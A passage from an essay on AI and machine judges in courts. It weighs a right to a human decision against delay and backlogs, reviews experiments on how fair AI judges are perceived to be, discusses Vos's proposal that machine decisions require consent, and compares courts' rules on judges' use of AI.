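Huq's right would have done more for Robodebt's victims than a right to a human decision, because a court that examined the averaging rule could have stopped all the false debts at once. It does less for someone with an unusual case. A tool that is right 99 percent of the time for every group may be as well calibrated as anyone can reasonably expect and still be wrong about Pell. The law entitles her to the benefit she qualifies for, however accurate the tool is on average. She needs some way to contest the decision in her own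 case as well as the tool itself.

A few scholars go further than Huq and argue for the opposite right, to an automated decision wherever machines outperform humans. If a program made half as many mistakes about asylum claims as officials do, insisting on officials would send more people back to danger. Nobody has shown that a program can decide asylum claims this accurately. But an unconditional right to a human judge would apply even if one could, and defenders of that right should say whether they accept this consequence.

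### Delay is also a denial of justice

The right to a fair trial includes a hearing without unreasonable delay. Satterthwaite notes that people awaiting trial make up about a third of the world's prisoners, and that many people in Brazil, where the court backlog is enormous, think faster adjudication is worth the risks of AI. In *What a difference a year makes*, Vos (2025) compared the couple of minutes an AI takes to assess an injury claim with the wait of about two years for a judge.

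Automating some cases can also help the people who still get a human judge. Suppose a court receives 12,000 cases a year and its judges can decide 10,000, so the backlog grows by 2,000. If software decides the simplest quarter, or 3,000 cases, the judges have 9,000 new cases left and can also decide 1,000 from the backlog.

The gain may not last, because AI also makes it cheaper to sue. In *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, Vos (2026) predicted many more claims because people can now use a chatbot to turn a pile of documents into an arguable case. If filings at the same court rise by a fifth, to 14,400, and software still handles a quarter, the judges receive 10,800 and the backlog grows again by 800 a year. The court might then feel pressure to classify more cases as simple.

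Governments can also reduce delay by hiring more judges or using software for work other than judging. In Nigeria, an organisation called Citizens' Gavel is trying to speed up pretrial release by scanning paper files and having AI draft legal opinions that help prosecutors assess whether someone could be released. It hopes to cut the time between arrest and release from months to days. If it succeeds, prisoners will get out sooner and humans will still decide their cases. Delay is the strongest argument for machine judges where a court has tried such measures and people still wait years.

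### Do people think machine judges are fair?

The Supreme Court of Pakistan held in 2025 that justice seems legitimate when people believe "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience". Being heard can matter even to someone who loses. It may also affect whether people obey the law, since earlier research found that they do so partly because they believe its procedures are fair.

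*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which ordinary people rated proceedings led by an AI judge as less fair than those led by a human. The gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing and when people could better understand its decision, and in some circumstances they rated AI proceedings as no less fair than human ones. Participants seemed to favor human judges mainly because they believed humans decide more accurately and consider more of the case, and less because of warmth or other distinctively human qualities.

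If people prefer human judges mainly because they expect them to make fewer mistakes, better software could weaken that preference, and with it support for a right to a human judge. People who want a judge capable of mercy would still have that reason however accurate the software became.

In another experiment, people considered a model's risk predictions less fair than an analyst's, even though the predictions were identical, so the label alone affected their judgment. Biased errors tended to widen the difference. A study of 4,250 people found the same preference for human decisions in refugee placement, the allocation of daycare places and university admissions. It also found that decisions seemed fairer when the reasons given were tailored closely enough to the individual.

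The largest of these studies, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), tested human review in two experiments with 7,651 people. Participants considered sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Adding the human eliminated the fairness gap overall, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly in some other groups.

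Human review can help a court win public trust, but that trust is a poor measure of how well people are protected. A reviewer who approves everything could make a faulty system look fair. Most of the public would be satisfied with a decision approved this way, even though the British rules on "meaningful" human involvement might treat it as fully automated. Regulators therefore can't rely on public opinion to expose human review that provides no real check.

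Participants in these studies also judged descriptions of procedures and had nothing at stake. A man who has just lost custody of his daughter may care much more than they did about whether a human decided, and a woman who has waited two years for compensation may care less. Results from real litigants, reported separately for winners and losers, would be more useful.

### Vos's middle position

Vos thinks courts should automate some decisions but not impose machine judges on people. His usual example is personal injury damages, where the judge largely compares the injury with awards in earlier cases. He has also suggested valuing shares in shareholder disputes. In 2025 he argued that an AI assessment would be even more attractive if people could appeal to a human judge.

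Vos became more definite about consent over the following year. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) expected that courts would at first use machine decisions only by agreement, and that acceptance would become automatic as people saw how cheap and fast they were. In August, in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) said the rule of law requires resisting machine-made judicial decisions unless the parties give fully informed consent. He also thinks English courts would need new legislation, and he left open whether the law should guarantee a final appeal to a human judge in every case.

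He treats courts differently from other decision-makers mainly because they are the last resort. A pensioner can go to court if software gets a pension wrong, but a court's mistake usually stands if there is no further appeal. He also worries that the law would stop developing, because a model reflects what was known at one point in time and later generations may lose the ability to check it.

The first reason justifies having a human at the end of the process more clearly than at the start. Vos points to eBay, which reportedly settles 60 million disputes a year, 90 percent of them without human intervention. An unhappy eBay buyer may still be able to sue. A machine judgment with a full human rehearing would leave people in a similar position, provided the rehearing is cheap and the judge, unlike Idaho's hearing officers, can reconsider everything. The worry about stagnation is also manageable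 if enough difficult cases still reach human judges, who can change the law that the software applies.

#### Who decides that a case is simple?

Even in an injury claim, only part of the work is mechanical. Suppose a fixed scale sets compensation at £1,000 for a neck injury that lasts six months and £2,000 for one that lasts a year. A program can easily look up the sum, but it is harder to decide whether the claimant's neck still hurt in month ten or he was exaggerating, and a judge may have to hear him to do so. A court could reasonably let software calculate the award if the parties agree how long the injury lasted, and send the dispute to a judge if they don't.

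Pell's case shows why the agency shouldn't sort simple cases from difficult ones. To the agency, the case looked as simple as possible, with one annual figure, one threshold and some division. It was difficult only because the rule was wrong, which neither the program nor the caseworker would have noticed. A model trained to recognise simple cases would probably have made the same mistake, because thousands of similar files had gone through without objection.

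The claimant is a better judge of whether something has been missed. A rule could send a case to a person whenever either side asks, without requiring a reason. The free-text field in German tax returns does this in a small way. But silence shouldn't count as consent, because many people who don't object would never have known they had a choice. Only 6 percent of debt defendants in Los Angeles respond to the claim, so a court that gave machine decisions to everyone who failed to object could decide 94 percent of these cases by machine.

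Vos himself warned in April that pressure to reduce backlogs may keep courts from considering which cases suit a machine. To limit the effect of that pressure, a legislature could itself list the eligible types of case and have someone outside the court's management check a random sample of the software's decisions.

#### Would poorer people get the machines?

The most serious objection to Vos's proposal is that consent means less when it comes from someone who can't afford to wait. Suppose a judge would award an injured woman £5,000 in two years, and software offers her £4,500 today. If she can borrow at 5 percent a year, the later award is worth about £4,535 to her now, so she would do slightly better to wait. If she can borrow only at 40 percent, the later award is worth about £2,550. She would then take the software's offer even if it were £1,900 lower, so she has little choice but to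 consent.

Over time this could produce two court systems, with human judges for companies and software for people in debt. Vos is comfortable with some difference in treatment and argues that most people would accept rougher justice over £50 than over millions. That is sensible if the £50 means little to both sides, but a rule based on the amount alone works badly, for the reason Satterthwaite gives. A week's allowance is a small claim to the agency, but Pell needs it to pay her rent.

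Defenders of the proposal can fairly point to how little poorer people get now. Satterthwaite cites a 2019 survey in which 49 percent of people had faced a legal problem in the past two years, and fewer than a third of those had sought any advice. In Los Angeles, court staff spend about four minutes on each debt file. Many people have no realistic prospect of a patient judge, so a machine that reads the whole file could be an improvement. It could also be more accurate than the judge, in which case the richer litigants would lose out.

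How unfair the arrangement is therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to get a human judge. If the law limited the wait to, say, three months, the later £5,000 would be worth about £4,600 now to the woman with expensive credit, and she could afford to wait for it. The state could also waive the fee for a rehearing and bar its own agencies from insisting on an automated decision. Without measures like these, the people who agreed to give up a human judge would mostly be those who were short of money.

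### What courts forbid their judges to do

Judges started using AI before most courts had rules about it. Satterthwaite cites a 2023 UNESCO survey in which up to 44 percent of judges and other court professionals had used AI at work, but only 9 percent said their organisation had issued guidelines. Several courts have since issued guidelines, which differ in what they forbid.

| Rules | What they forbid | What they leave open |
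|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, guidance for judges (October 2025) | Relying on AI output without checking it; putting private information into a public chatbot | Using checked output to help prepare a judgment |
| Kerala, India, High Court policy for district courts (July 2025) | Using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment | Approved tools for tasks such as translation, with a record of each use |
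| China, Supreme People's Court opinion (December 2022) | Letting AI decide in place of a judge, however advanced it becomes | AI recommendations for the judge to consider |
| Federal Court of Canada, principles (December 2023) | Using AI to make judgments or orders without consulting the public first | Administrative uses |

Kerala's rule is the strictest as written. It would stop a judge from asking a chatbot who should win, while the English guidance mainly requires the judge to check the answer. A proper check would catch invented precedents like those in the Quebec judgment, but could miss evidence that a draft leaves out.

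China's rule bans machine decisions but lets machines recommend them, so a judge still formally makes every decision. Such a ban may achieve little. Vos observes that a judge who receives 1,000 recommendations will end up approving them under time pressure. Checking them properly, at ten minutes each, would take 167 hours, or more than a month of full-time work.

Bans on AI "decisions" also depend on a boundary between deciding and assisting that both Vos and Satterthwaite find hard to draw. A summary of the evidence is not itself a decision, but one that omits the weekly pay records may determine the outcome of Pell's case. A court can more easily enforce a rule that names specific tasks, for example by forbidding judges to use AI to assess a witness's honesty or to draft reasons before they have recorded a provisional result. Kerala's requirement to record each use of AI helps with enforcement,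 because otherwise a court depends on judges to report themselves. Vos thinks some judges will be tempted to go beyond their guidance.

In December 2025, UNESCO published guidelines for courts and tribunals with 15 principles (Rath, 2025). They address court systems as well as individual judges. CADE Project's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes their aim as making courts more efficient and improving access to justice without harming human judgment, fairness or rights. The guidelines are not binding, so their effect depends on whether courts adopt the principles as rules.

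Most of these rules govern how judges behave and give litigants little they can use. Judges in England and Wales, for example, don't generally have to disclose that they used AI to prepare a judgment. Under such a rule, Pell would find it hard to enforce even a firm right to a human judge, because the judgment would carry a judge's name whether the judge wrote it or only signed it.
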